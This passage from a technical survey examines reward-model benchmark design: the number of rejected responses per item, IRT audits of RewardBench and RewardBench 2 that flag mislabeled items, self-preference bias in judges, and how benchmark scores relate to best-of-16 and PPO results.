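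The rule mattered more in Chen and colleagues' tests. On short answers, all 20 judges did worse when both answers in a pair came from the same model, by ten points on average. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 58% on same-model pairs and 81% on pairs from different models. On long answers, the average difference was only about one point, and six judges did better on same-model pairs. The stronger models may have written more of the correct short answers, and their style may have helped the judges. Mixing models reveals the correct answer only if some models supply mostly correct responses and others mostly incorrect ones.

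### Which questions survive

A four-response item needs one correct response and three wrong ones, which rules out many questions. For the mathematics subset, Malik and colleagues took five solutions from each of eight models, or 40 per problem. The table shows how often 40 solutions would include at least three wrong ones if each solution were correct with the same probability, independently of the others.

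| Solutions that are correct | At least 1 wrong | At least 3 wrong | At least 9 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 78% | 2% |
| 95% | 87% | 32% | under 1% |
| 99% | 33% | 1% | under 1% |

Problems that models nearly always solve therefore drop out, and more drop out as k rises. A benchmark with nine wrong answers per item can be harder than one with a single wrong answer partly because its problems are harder, apart from any effect of the scoring rule.

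Very hard problems drop out for a different reason. Malik and colleagues treated the most common final answer as correct, which fails when most models make the same mistake. People then checked every item, but they could only choose among the problems left after the earlier steps.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers responses that are often thousands of words long. Most of its items have one chosen response and three rejected ones, but the mathematical reasoning items are pairs because the researchers had trouble finding three incorrect solutions for each correct one. The overall score therefore averages strict accuracy at k = 4 with pairwise accuracy, which have different chance baselines.

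Checking labels with language models filters the questions in another way. For Factuality, GPT-4o first labeled each response accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four responses in each item, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of items where the two models disagreed. This removes many wrong labels, but probably also removes difficult items that one of the models judged correctly.

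Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have picked the labelled response in every item that remained after filtering, yet it scores only 73.3% when evaluated on the finished subset. This is probably because the task is worded differently. During filtering, the model had to pick the most accurate response, whereas in the benchmark it has to pick the best one or give a rating from 1 to 10. Some of the difficulty of Factuality may therefore come from having to recognize that accuracy is the criterion.

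### Strong writers and weak writers

In Long-form RewardBench, the chosen responses come largely from leading commercial models and the rejected ones mostly from smaller models. A reward model could therefore score well by recognizing text from stronger models, without identifying the errors in a particular response.

Huang and colleagues had more than 15 models answer the prompts, and GPT-4o scored each response. The researchers picked a response at random as the chosen one and took three lower-scoring responses as the rejected ones. If fewer than three responses scored lower, they picked again. They say this requirement is why weak models supply fewer of the chosen responses, since a weak model's response rarely has three worse ones.

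The requirement for three wrong answers probably explains only a small part of the gap between chosen and rejected responses. If a prompt has 15 responses ranked from best to worst and the rejected ones are picked at random from those below the chosen one, the average rank is 6.5 for chosen responses and 11.3 for rejected ones. With only one rejected response per item, the averages would be 7.5 and 11.8, which is almost as large a gap, because better responses are more likely to be chosen for any k. A second check probably widened the gap, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had to judge the chosen response clearly better than all three others.

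One sign of the imbalance is length. In the four subsets that GPT-4o scored, chosen responses are on average 33% to 56% longer than rejected ones. In the reasoning subset, where the labels depend on correctness, they are only 5% longer. Huang and colleagues argue that this isn't necessarily a bias, because a long-form answer often needs detail. That is reasonable, but a reward model's high score could then reflect either good judgment or a simple preference for length.

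The researchers also ran a test that avoids this problem. Gemini 2.5 wrote responses of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and the researchers inserted a false or harmful passage into one copy and a similar but true or harmless passage at the same point in another. The two copies have the same writer and nearly the same length, so only the inserted passage can affect which one is preferred. GPT-4o did worse as responses grew longer, and worst when the error was in the middle. A Skywork reward model was less affected by length but caught errors more often when they were near the end.

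Designers can also test for clues after building the items. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes training a simple classifier on the frequencies of 150 common function words, such as "the" and "of", which carry almost no information about content. If the classifier can tell chosen responses from rejected ones, a reward model could do so by style alone. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, for example, a model trained to prefer certain captions to machine-written ones learned to recognize human authors instead of quality. On a benchmark where machines had written both responses, it tended to prefer the wrong one.

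### Reward models that favor their relatives

A reward model keeps most of the language model it started from, and this affects which models' responses it scores highly. Malik and colleagues used reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen to score eight language models' responses to 977 prompts. The reward models based on each family ranked that family's responses higher than the other reward models did.

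Differences in response quality can't explain the result, because every reward model ranked the same responses. Training data also played a part. Reward models trained on the Tulu preference data, which include responses from Tulu models, ranked Tulu's responses higher. But the preference for the base model remained when Malik and colleagues compared only reward models with the same training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces a related effect to the language models that reward models are built from. Llama-based reward models favor words related to agency, Gemma-based ones favor words related to communion, and the original language models show the same difference.

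Of 20 chatbot judges in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favored their own responses, nine were biased against them and three showed almost no bias.

Even a slight preference for its own family's responses can change a reward model's benchmark score. Suppose a reward model with d = 1 scores those responses 0.2 standard deviations higher. Its strict accuracy at k = 4, normally 55%, would rise to 61% if its family wrote all the chosen responses and none of the rejected ones, and fall to 49% if its family wrote all the rejected ones and none of the chosen ones. Two equally good reward models could therefore score 12 points apart because of which models wrote the answers.

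When one model writes all four responses, a reward model's lean toward that model's family cancels out within the item because each response gets the same bonus. A mixed pool instead relies on no family writing most of the chosen or most of the rejected responses across the benchmark. Malik and colleagues cite the lean as a reason for using many models. The Factuality pool has nine, including large and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Tulu, but a large pool isn't sufficient if one family supplies most of the correct answers.

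### Every response takes its turn

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) makes every response the chosen one once, so that responses from stronger models have no advantage. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 sets has four responses to the same basic request, written in clearly different styles by models from a pool of seven. A language model then writes a new prompt to suit each response. In a set about armed robbery, the short, formal response is chosen for a prompt that asks for a precise legal definition, but rejected for one that asks for an explanation suitable for a safety workshop with teenagers.

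A reward model that ignored the prompt and always scored the same response highest would be right for one prompt in four, the same as chance. Its pairwise accuracy would be 50%, because each pair appears once in each direction. So a preference for a particular writer, length or style can't raise the score by itself.

The best strict accuracy is 49.3% and the best pairwise accuracy is 70.0%. The normal model predicts a strict accuracy of 47% from a pairwise accuracy of 70%, so the format alone is enough to explain the gap, though Zhou and Li take it as a sign that reward models have particular trouble choosing among several candidates. The low pairwise accuracy is more informative because it shows that reward models often miss what a prompt requires even with only two responses to compare.

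The design works better for questions of style and audience than for questions of fact. An 80° angle isn't obtuse under any prompt, so the design couldn't replace the wrong answers to the triangle question.

### Fixed sets and fresh draws

RewardBench 2 gives every reward model the same three wrong answers to each prompt. People can check a fixed set by hand, and everyone who uses it gets comparable results. But a reward model may score one particular wrong answer unusually high, and whether the set includes that answer is partly luck.

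Drawing several sets of wrong answers from a larger pool and averaging the results makes the score depend less on which answers happen to be drawn. Suppose a prompt has 12 wrong answers and a reward model scores only one of them above the correct answer. A fixed item with three of the 12 would give the model either full credit or none. Over many random draws, the model would pass 75% of the time, because that is how often the draw leaves out that answer. If two wrong answers outscored the correct one, it would pass 55% of the time. Redrawing does not reduce the noise that comes from the choice of prompts.

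*AceMath* redraws the correct solutions as well as the wrong ones, and each of a problem's 64 solutions appears in about 12 of the 100 draws. A draw of eight can contain any number of correct solutions, including none, so even a perfect reward model would average only 77.2% over the seven problem sets. The best model tested averages 69.5%.

Fixed items separate AceMath-72B-RM from InternLM2-7B-Reward far more clearly than random draws do. With random draws on the MATH500 problems, AceMath-72B-RM leads by about 8 points, 86.7% to 79.0%. On RewardMATH's fixed items, which use problems from the same set, it leads by about 32 points, 68.9% to 37.3%. The random draws are easier because many contain several correct solutions, but they are closer to what a user would experience.

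Choosing wrong answers at random from a pool requires reliable labels for the whole pool. *AceMath* can check final answers automatically, but checking 64 essays per prompt by hand would be very expensive. A designer who can afford only a few labels may do better to label a few varied and tempting wrong answers.

### Three errors, or one error three times

Suppose one reward model catches any given kind of error 70% of the time and a better one catches it 80% of the time. If an item's three wrong answers each contain a different error, and catching one doesn't affect the chance of catching another, the models pass 34% and 51% of items. If all three wrong answers repeat one error, a model that catches it once catches it every time, so the models pass 70% and 80%. With 183 items, the difference between the models is 3.3 standard errors in the first case and 2.2 in the second. The repeated wrong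 answers add reading time but almost no information, which fits the poor results Kim and colleagues got from three restyled versions of one wrong answer.

Wrong answers from three different language models may not contain three different errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to share a wrong answer if they had the same developer or a similar design. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, so wrong answers drawn only from the best models may be less varied than the number of models would suggest.

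Multiple-choice tests exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they offer only a few ways to be wrong. It is less certain how alike models are in open-ended writing. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim that models' open-ended responses are strikingly similar. They found that much of the similarity came from answering the same prompt, although some remained after they accounted for this.

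In mathematics, a designer can get variety by requiring three different wrong final answers, a requirement the triangle question would fail. But the most common mistake is often common because it is tempting, and a rare one may be too obviously wrong for a reward model to prefer it. A sensible compromise is to include the common mistake once and fill the other two places with different mistakes that at least some reward models score above the correct answer.

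## Item-level evidence from human exams and from language models

Exam researchers have been testing how many wrong options a question needs since the 1920s. In *Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items* (2005), Michael Rodriguez combined 80 years of these experiments and recommended one right option and two wrong ones. Cutting a question from four options to three made it about four percentage points easier. It hardly changed discrimination (how sharply a question separates strong test-takers from weak ones) or reliability (how consistently a test would rank the same people if they took a similar one again).

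The third wrong option usually adds little because few people pick it. Exam writers call a wrong option a functioning distractor if it attracts some test-takers, often at least 5%, and attracts weak ones more than strong ones. In *How Many Options Is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* (1993), Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing looked for such options in three testing programs and found that questions seldom had more than three useful options.

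There is also a mathematical argument for three options per question. In 1964 the psychologist Amos Tversky considered a test with a fixed total number of options. With 12 options, a test can have six two-option questions, four three-option questions or three four-option questions. These allow 2⁶ = 64, 3⁴ = 81 and 4³ = 64 different sets of answers, so three-option questions can tell the most test-takers apart. The argument assumes that every option is equally useful and that it matters which wrong option someone picks. In the normal model, only whether the top answer is right matters, and pairs usually did better for a fixed number of labeled responses.

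### What carries over to reward models

Rodriguez recommends three-option questions partly because students can answer more of them in an hour than four-option questions, and the extra questions cover more of the subject. A reward model has no time limit, so an extra wrong answer instead means more work for the benchmark's makers, who have to find and check it.

A student can also rule out two absurd options and guess between the rest. An ordinary reward model can't use this strategy because it scores each response separately. Absurd responses still lose to better ones, since they get low scores.

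The idea of a functioning distractor carries over well to reward models, where a rejected response functions if some models score it above the chosen one. On Focus, the median model in the main table from Malik and colleagues scores 94.2. If errors are spread evenly, each of an item's three rejected responses therefore gets the top score from only about 2% of models. Few of these responses would pass the 5% test. On Precise Instruction Following, where the median is 45.0, the same calculation gives about 18% each.

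In the normal model, removing one of three wrong answers raises a middling reward model's strict accuracy from 55% to 63%, twice the effect Rodriguez found. The normal model treats all wrong answers as equally tempting, while exam researchers often removed the option that the fewest people chose. The exam evidence therefore doesn't reliably predict what happens when a designer draws wrong answers at random from one pool, but it is a good reason not to add a weak one just to reach four answers.

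### Item response theory

Exam researchers usually study single questions with item response theory, which estimates the ability of every test-taker and the properties of every question together. Its four-parameter version gives the probability that a test-taker with ability θ (theta) gets an item right as

P = c + (u − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- The difficulty b is the ability at which P is halfway between its lowest and highest values.
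- The discrimination a sets how steeply P rises around that point.
- The floor c is the probability for a very weak test-taker. Pure guessing among k responses gives 1/k, but the floor can be lower if one wrong answer is especially tempting.
- The ceiling u is the probability for a very strong test-taker. It should be close to 1, and a much lower value suggests that something is wrong with the item.

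Ability has no natural unit, so researchers usually set its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Suppose a four-response item has discrimination a = 8, difficulty b, a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%. A model a quarter of a standard deviation below b gets the item right 34% of the time, and a model a quarter above gets it right 91% of the time. For a pair with the same a and b, the floor is 50% and the figures are 56% and 94%. The four-response item therefore separates the two models by 57 percentage points and the pair by 38, although both have the same discrimination.

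For this reason, a alone can't show which format measures ability better. The information per item does take the floor into account. For a model whose ability matches the item's difficulty, it is

information = a²(1 − c) / (4(1 + c))

if the ceiling is 1. This comes to a²/12 for a pair and 3a²/20 for a four-response item, or 1.8 times as much. A pair needs an a about 1.34 times as high to be equally informative.

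### A panel of 114 models

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, published in 2026 by Sander Land and Daniel Bikel of the company Writer, is the largest application of this method to reward model benchmarks. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Only six of the models are reward models. The others are chatbots that read all of an item's responses and pick the best, and they range from a model with 0.8 billion parameters to the largest commercial models. Land also co-wrote RewardBench 2.

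The items include 1,385 from RewardBench 2, none of them from its Ties subset, and 2,652 from the original RewardBench. Land and Bikel first removed items that give no information about the panel, mostly because every chatbot gave the same answer. They also removed a few on which the most popular answer was invalid or tied.

| Subset | k | Items | Removed as uninformative | Discrimination (a) | Flagged as likely mislabeled |
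|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 2 | 280 | 84 | 6.6 | 13% |
| RewardBench Chat-Hard | 2 | 443 | 31 | 7.4 | 10% |
| RewardBench Safety | 2 | 583 | 185 | 8.1 | 4% |
| RewardBench Reasoning | 2 | 1,346 | 226 | 10.7 | under 1% |
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | 4 | 380 | 0 | 3.6 | 10% |
| RewardBench 2 Precise Instruction Following | 4 | 112 | 0 | 9.8 | 21% |
| RewardBench 2 Math | 4 | 149 | 2 | 8.6 | 9% |
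| RewardBench 2 Safety | 4 | 337 | 9 | 5.8 | 7% |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | 4 | 407 | 1 | 9.9 | 10% |

RewardBench 2 lost 12 items, or 0.9%, while RewardBench lost 526, or 20%. The format should account for part of the difference, because three wrong answers give the weaker models three chances to make a mistake. If each of an item's three pairs had a 20% chance of a unanimous verdict, independent of the other two, 0.8% of four-response items would be unanimous.

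That almost exactly matches the observed figure, but partly by coincidence. Results on pairs with the same chosen response are correlated, so the format alone should have left more unanimous items than were observed. Harder prompts and better wrong answers probably explain the difference. Pairs can do nearly as well if they are hard enough. JudgeBench, which is entirely pairwise, lost only 8 of its 249 items.

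The unanimity rule did not use results from the six reward models. An item that every chatbot gets right could still distinguish between reward models, so "uninformative" here means uninformative about chatbots.

### Four responses and discrimination

Fitted discrimination is not uniformly higher with four responses than with two. It ranges from 3.6 to 9.9 across the RewardBench 2 subsets and from 6.6 to 10.7 across the RewardBench subsets. At this stage, Land and Bikel estimated one discrimination parameter, a, for each subset, with the floor fixed at 1/2 or 1/4 and the ceiling at 1.

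Correcting for the floor makes RewardBench 2 look better. Malik and colleagues designed three of its subsets as improvements on older ones, so these allow the closest comparisons. At the items' own difficulty, a Focus item carries 3.2 times as much information as a Chat-Hard pair, and a mathematics item carries 1.2 times as much as a Reasoning pair. A four-response safety item carries only 0.9 times as much as an old safety pair. But almost a third of the old safety pairs dropped out before the fit, and the new items come out ahead if those pairs are counted as carrying zero information.

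None of this isolates the effect of k, because the content changed at the same time. RM-Bench shows how much content can matter. Its code items are all pairs and use the same programming problems, but their discrimination is 6.6 when the correct answer has the more elaborate style and 15.0, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed, when the incorrect answer has it. Changing the style made a larger difference than anything in the comparison between RewardBench and RewardBench 2.

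Factuality has the lowest discrimination in the table, and this may also have little to do with its format. The procedure gives each model a single ability score across all seven benchmarks. About half of the items come from RM-Bench and another 30% are mathematics questions from two exam-style tests, so the score mostly reflects performance on those items. A subset has high discrimination if it ranks models in the same order as the rest of the collection. If spotting false statements is a somewhat separate skill, Factuality would have low discrimination even if it measured that skill precisely.

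Reward models seem to have a different profile from chatbots. Land and Bikel re-estimated each model's ability on each subset and found that the six reward models do better on preference benchmarks than their overall ability predicts, especially on RewardBench 2, and worse on exam questions. The differences are typically 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. Because the panel has only six reward models, the fitted values mainly describe how well items separate chatbots, and it remains uncertain how well the items separate reward models from each other.

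### More wrong answers, more chances for a wrong label

Each additional rejected response is another opportunity for the benchmark's makers to label a good response as bad. Suppose each rejected response has probability q of being at least as good as the chosen one, independently of the others. The item is sound only if this happens to none of them, so the probability that the item is broken is

1 − (1 − q)^(k−1)

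With q = 0.03, the share of spoiled items is 3% for pairs, 8.7% for four-response items and 24% for ten-response items. A labeling process that is good enough for pairs can therefore spoil about a quarter of a benchmark with nine rejected answers per item.

These errors lower strict accuracy even for a perfect judge. If every mislabeled response is as good as the chosen one, and the judge picks at random among equally good responses, its expected strict accuracy is 98.5% on pairs, 95.6% on four-response items and 87.5% on ten-response items. Its average pairwise accuracy would be 98.5% in all three cases, because each bad label affects only one of an item's comparisons. A score in the high eighties on a ten-response test could therefore be the best possible.

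The formula leaves out errors in the chosen response, which break an item regardless of k. It also overstates how much the share of broken items grows with k if errors cluster. For example, an ambiguous prompt may make all three rejected responses defensible, and that item would have been broken with only one rejected response too. Where a program can check the final answer, as in most mathematics problems, q should be well below 3%.

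### Finding the wrong labels

When an item's label is wrong, better models agree with it less often. To find such items, Land and Bikel held the models' abilities fixed and fitted a curve to each item's answers twice, once with a ceiling of 1 and once with a ceiling of 0, which makes the curve fall as ability rises. They flagged an item if the falling curve fit better.

This flagged 874 of 19,164 items, or 5%. To check the flags, GPT-5.4 read each item along with other models' arguments for and against the label. It judged 81% of the flagged items and 3% of the unflagged ones to be either mislabeled or subjective (having no single best answer). Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% had wrong labels.

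In RewardBench 2, the method flags 10% of the items that entered the fit, compared with 4% in RewardBench. This is close to the formula's prediction that a 4% error rate on pairs would become 11.5% with three rejected responses. However, RewardBench's rate is low mainly because of its large Reasoning subset, where labels come from tests or reference solutions. Without that subset the rate is 8%, not far below RewardBench 2's. The highest rate is 32%, on RM-Bench's hard chat pairs, where a correct one-sentence answer is often matched against a detailed answer that contains a small mistake.

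Precise Instruction Following has the highest rate within RewardBench 2, at 21% (23 of 112 items). In one of them, the user asks what they would see while approaching a distant child at the speed of light, and the response must include at least ten single-word palindromes of five letters or more. The chosen response highlights ten words, but only seven count, because "Deed" and "Mom" are too short and "Rottor" is a misspelling. One of the rejected responses also breaks the instruction, but with eight valid palindromes it comes closer than the response labeled correct, and it handles the physics better.

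A Focus item fails in another way, because a response to a slightly different question can still be the best answer to the original one. The prompt asks for the first case of religious worship in human history. One rejected response cites burials from about 100,000 years ago, while the chosen response stops at cave art, grave goods and a temple site from around 9600 BCE. Nearly all the strong models preferred the rejected response.

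The method can't find every wrong label, because the first filter removes items that all the chatbots got wrong. Land and Bikel checked these 27 items by hand. One is a RewardBench 2 mathematics item in which the chosen solution confuses a lowercase c with a capital C, while a rejected solution distinguishes them. People had checked every item in that subset, and this one had passed.

### How far to trust the flags

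The 21% is the share of items flagged, not confirmed as wrong. A difficult item can produce the same pattern as a wrong label if weak models guess and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong answer. This happened with six questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test whose labels Land and Bikel treated as correct. Precise Instruction Following seems especially prone to this, because a model that can't reliably count sentences or letters may pick the best-written response instead. Land and Bikel found cases in this subset where the chosen response followed the constraint best but most models voted for a more fluent one.

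The labels used to check the flags are also fallible because they came from a language model, GPT-5.4. It endorsed the benchmark's label on the palindrome item, apparently because it relied on other models' incorrect counts. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models in the panel. Refitting everything without it left the ranking of suspicious items almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.999, but this test would not reveal a mistake that most language models share. Land and Bikel partly addressed this by reviewing the most strongly flagged items themselves, including eight from Precise Instruction Following.

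Benchmark designers could use the method routinely, because it needs only a record of which model got which item right. But it needs a fairly large panel of models. The share of real errors among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

### How much room is left on RewardBench 2

The best overall scores on RewardBench 2 have stayed in the mid-eighties since 2025. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest score in the main table from Malik and colleagues, at 84.1. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.0 for a chatbot that consults scoring guides and checklists and can run code before it decides. The same chatbot scores 86.0 when it also gets material prepared for individual items, and 81.1 without any of these aids. Each score has a standard error of about one point, so 85.0 is not clearly better than 84.1.

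Published tables can give a different impression because they leave out some models. The September 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues has a top score of 78.2, but it omits Skywork's Llama-based model. The newest chatbots don't clearly do better either. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 75% for GPT-6 on 100 prompts, 20 from each subset except Ties. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 83%.

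Scoring the same items as sets of four and as pairs shows how much of the remaining room for improvement comes from the format. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested several judges on the four-response items from RewardBench 2, then again with each item split into three pairs. The last column below gives the four-response score that the normal model predicts from the pairwise score.

| Judge | How it judges | Pairs | Four responses | Predicted |
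|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B | Scores each response separately | 95.0% | 87.6% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B | Chatbot, reads the responses together | 82.7% | 73.2% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | Chatbot, reads the responses together | 75.8% | 67.5% | 55% |
| CLM-v0.1-8B | Compares embeddings of prompt and response | 59.3% | 35.1% | 34% |

The Skywork model is 12 points short of a perfect score with four responses and five points short with pairs. The normal model's prediction is accurate to about one point for the two judges that score responses separately, but the two chatbots do better on four responses than it predicts, by 8 and 13 points. Seeing all four answers may help them work out what an item is testing, though the wording of the two prompts also differs. Changing k can therefore change the gap between a chatbot and an ordinary reward model even when the items stay the same. Skywork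 leads Qwen3-32B by 12 points on pairs and by 14 with four responses, while the normal model would have predicted a lead of about 23 with four.

The best scores on Focus and Safety are close to the maximum, so there is little room for improvement on those subsets. Precise Instruction Following has more room, but specialized methods are already reducing it. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a judge that learns its scoring criteria and scores 81.9 on this subset, compared with 64.1 for Skywork. The same judge scores only 72.4 on Safety.

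If all the flags on Precise Instruction Following were right, a judge that always rejected the wrong labels would score at most 79%. The score of 81.9 is slightly higher. Sampling error could explain the difference, but some of the flagged labels may also be correct, or the judge may have learned the benchmark's way of labeling.

Some reward models do far worse than chance here. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) lists nine models that reason in text before judging, with scores from 9.4% to 36.9%. The lowest score, from a 7-billion-parameter model, is more than four standard errors below the 25% chance baseline. This may be because the models judged one pair at a time, as the generative judges in RMB did, which would lower the chance baseline to 12.5%.

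### The Skywork anomaly

Most reward models tend to disagree with the flagged labels, which is the desired result. On the preference benchmarks, they agree with the label on 38% of flagged items. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model agrees on 78%, which Land and Bikel describe as far outside the range of both the other reward models and the chatbots. Its agreement rate on the exam questions is normal.

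They suggest two explanations. The model's training data, about 40 million pairs drawn from public preference datasets, may include benchmark items or their sources. Or its developers may have tuned their data and choice of models to these benchmarks, without necessarily training on the items. Skywork has not released the training data for this generation of models, so outsiders can't check for overlap.

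A more innocent explanation is that the model applies the same rule as the benchmark. By Land and Bikel's counts, 374 of the 503 most strongly flagged preference items come from RM-Bench, which often labels a very short correct answer as better than a detailed one with a small error. RM-Bench is designed to reward models that ignore length and formatting and judge answers only by their errors, and such a model would agree with many of these labels.

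Scores from other models in the same family make this explanation less convincing. The model scores 92.8 on RM-Bench, while *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists six others in the family with scores between 74.4 and 82.6. The closest in size, based on Qwen3-8B, scores 82.6. Size doesn't seem to explain the gap, since going from 4 to 8 billion parameters adds one point in the Qwen versions, while going from 3 to 8 billion adds almost 12 in the Llama versions. The base model could still matter, because the two Llama versions start from different releases.

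The direct effect on RewardBench 2 is probably small. Only 63 of the benchmark's items in the fit, about 4.6%, are strongly flagged. If Skywork matched 38% of these labels instead of 78%, its accuracy would fall by less than two points, while its overall lead over its Qwen3-8B sibling is 5.7 points. But if the model was trained on benchmark items, its scores on correctly labeled items would also be too high, and we can't tell from the flagged items by how much.

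## Whether scores predict results in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning

Developers use benchmark scores to choose reward models, so a higher score should mean better results when the model is used. Malik and colleagues tested this for RewardBench 2 in best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning. The same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, generated the responses in the first test and was the policy in the second.

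### Best-of-16 sampling with 113 reward models

For the sampling test, Tulu generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models scored the responses, and the researchers graded the one it scored highest as if it were Tulu's only answer. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests.

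The Factuality subset had the highest correlation with these results. It also had the lowest discrimination in Land and Bikel's item-level analysis, but most of the models in that analysis were chatbots, so a subset with low discrimination there can still be a good guide to reward models. The mathematics subset predicted results on the two mathematics tests and on coding especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests directly requires the skills they measure. Results on IFEval (instruction following) and PopQA (factual questions) were the hardest to predict, but they also had relatively low correlations with results on the other tests.

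Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak generator. They also tried stronger models of similar size, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but too many of the 16 responses were correct. If a generator is right 95% of the time on every prompt, so is a random pick from its responses. Even a perfect reward model can then add only five points, compared with almost 50 when the generator is right half the time. With the stronger generators, results on the seven tests no longer correlated even with each other. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies where the choice of reward model makes a substantial difference to the output.

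The wide range of quality among the reward models also partly explains the high correlation. Malik and colleagues list individual results for 17 models, including three of the models they deliberately made bad by training them on reversed preferences. Across all 17, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results is 0.91. Without those three, it is 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.9. A developer choosing between decent reward models should probably expect a correlation closer to 0.65.

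### PPO with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues used the same 17 reward models to train Tulu with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm from the earlier experiments. They measured each policy's average score on nine tests. Tulu averaged 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
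| Built on Tulu, with reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row produced almost equally good policies, although their benchmark scores differ by 19 points. The three in the last row have the highest benchmark scores and the best sampling results, but they produced worse policies than any of the nine. The top scorer, at 72.6, improved Tulu by only 0.4 points, while the lowest scorer among the nine, at 49.8, improved it by 6.1.

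Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72. Without the three models that have reversed preferences, it is −0.72. A developer can therefore use the benchmark to rule out a very bad reward model, but among the other models in this sample, those with higher scores tended to give worse PPO results.

Malik and colleagues attribute the reversal to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same original Llama model, but different developers trained them further in different ways. The reward models trained only on Skywork data had a milder mismatch, because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The gap remained when the researchers loosened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Still, the evidence for the larger effect comes from three reward models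 and one policy.

They advise applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model rather than downloading the finished reward model. This is sensible, though training a reward model costs more than choosing one from a leaderboard.

It is less clear why the nine matched reward models gave such similar results. Another version of Tulu, trained directly on the preference data without a separate reward model, scores 60.3, so the data may have set the limit. For each reward model, Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint (saved version) from several training runs, which hides any differences in how soon a policy starts to get worse.

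### Spread and usefulness

The nine matched reward models' scores span a much wider range on RewardBench 2 than on other benchmarks. The table below shows the range on five tests. The correlations are calculated from the individual results that Malik and colleagues list. Preference Proxy Evaluations appears twice because one part is based on correct answers and another on people's votes.

| Benchmark | Range of scores, in points | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
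|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 18.7 | 0.71 | −0.26 |
| RewardBench | 9.7 | 0.52 | −0.10 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | 4.1 | 0.64 | −0.44 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human preference | 4.0 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| RM-Bench | 3.2 | 0.49 | −0.32 |

With nine models, a correlation must be at least about 0.67, positive or negative, to be statistically significant. None of the five benchmarks significantly predicts the PPO results. For best-of-16 sampling, the human-preference pairs predicted results at least as well as RewardBench 2, though their scores spanned only about a fifth of the range. Much of RewardBench 2's correlation depends on the weakest model. Without that model, its correlation falls to 0.35, while the correlation for the human-preference pairs falls only to 0.78.

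An overall score on RewardBench 2 has a standard error of about one point, so the wide range of scores reflects real differences between these reward models and not just noise. However, those differences had no visible effect on the policies. A wider spread makes reward models easier to tell apart, which helps a developer only if the differences matter for the intended use.

The five tests also rank reward models similarly. Across all 17 models, the correlations between tests are 0.95 or higher, except those involving the human-preference pairs, which are 0.89 to 0.94. The three bad reward models inflate these figures because they rank at the bottom on every test. Among the nine matched reward models, RewardBench 2 still correlates at 0.86 to 0.90 with the other three accuracy tests, but only at 0.42 with the human-preference pairs.

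In this sample, using four responses instead of two lowered the scores and spread them out without changing the models' ranking much. The result may not hold for other reward models, because Malik and colleagues trained all 17 themselves. For models from other developers, they found a weaker correlation between scores on the two versions of RewardBench, and they suspect that some of those developers had tuned their models to the first version.

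### RMB's lists and pairs

Zhou and colleagues compared the two formats more directly, using RMB's pairs and lists. They had each ordinary reward model pick the best of five responses on four outside tests, then ranked the reward models by the quality of their picks. MixEval, its harder version and Arena-Hard test general ability and helpfulness, and AdvBench tests resistance to harmful requests. In some runs one language model wrote all five responses, and in others five different models wrote one each.

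Rankings from the lists generally correlated better with these results than rankings from the pairs did. This is some of the best evidence for the longer format, since the lists and pairs share a pool of prompts, responses and GPT-4 ratings. But the lists also contain some easier comparisons that the pairs leave out, so k is not the only difference. RewardBench predicted the results poorly.

RMB's leaderboard also has only eight ordinary reward models, a sample so small that a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant. The advantage varied between tests and generators. Zhou and colleagues tried giving more weight to items on which two large language models voted consistently, but this did not raise the correlations for either format.

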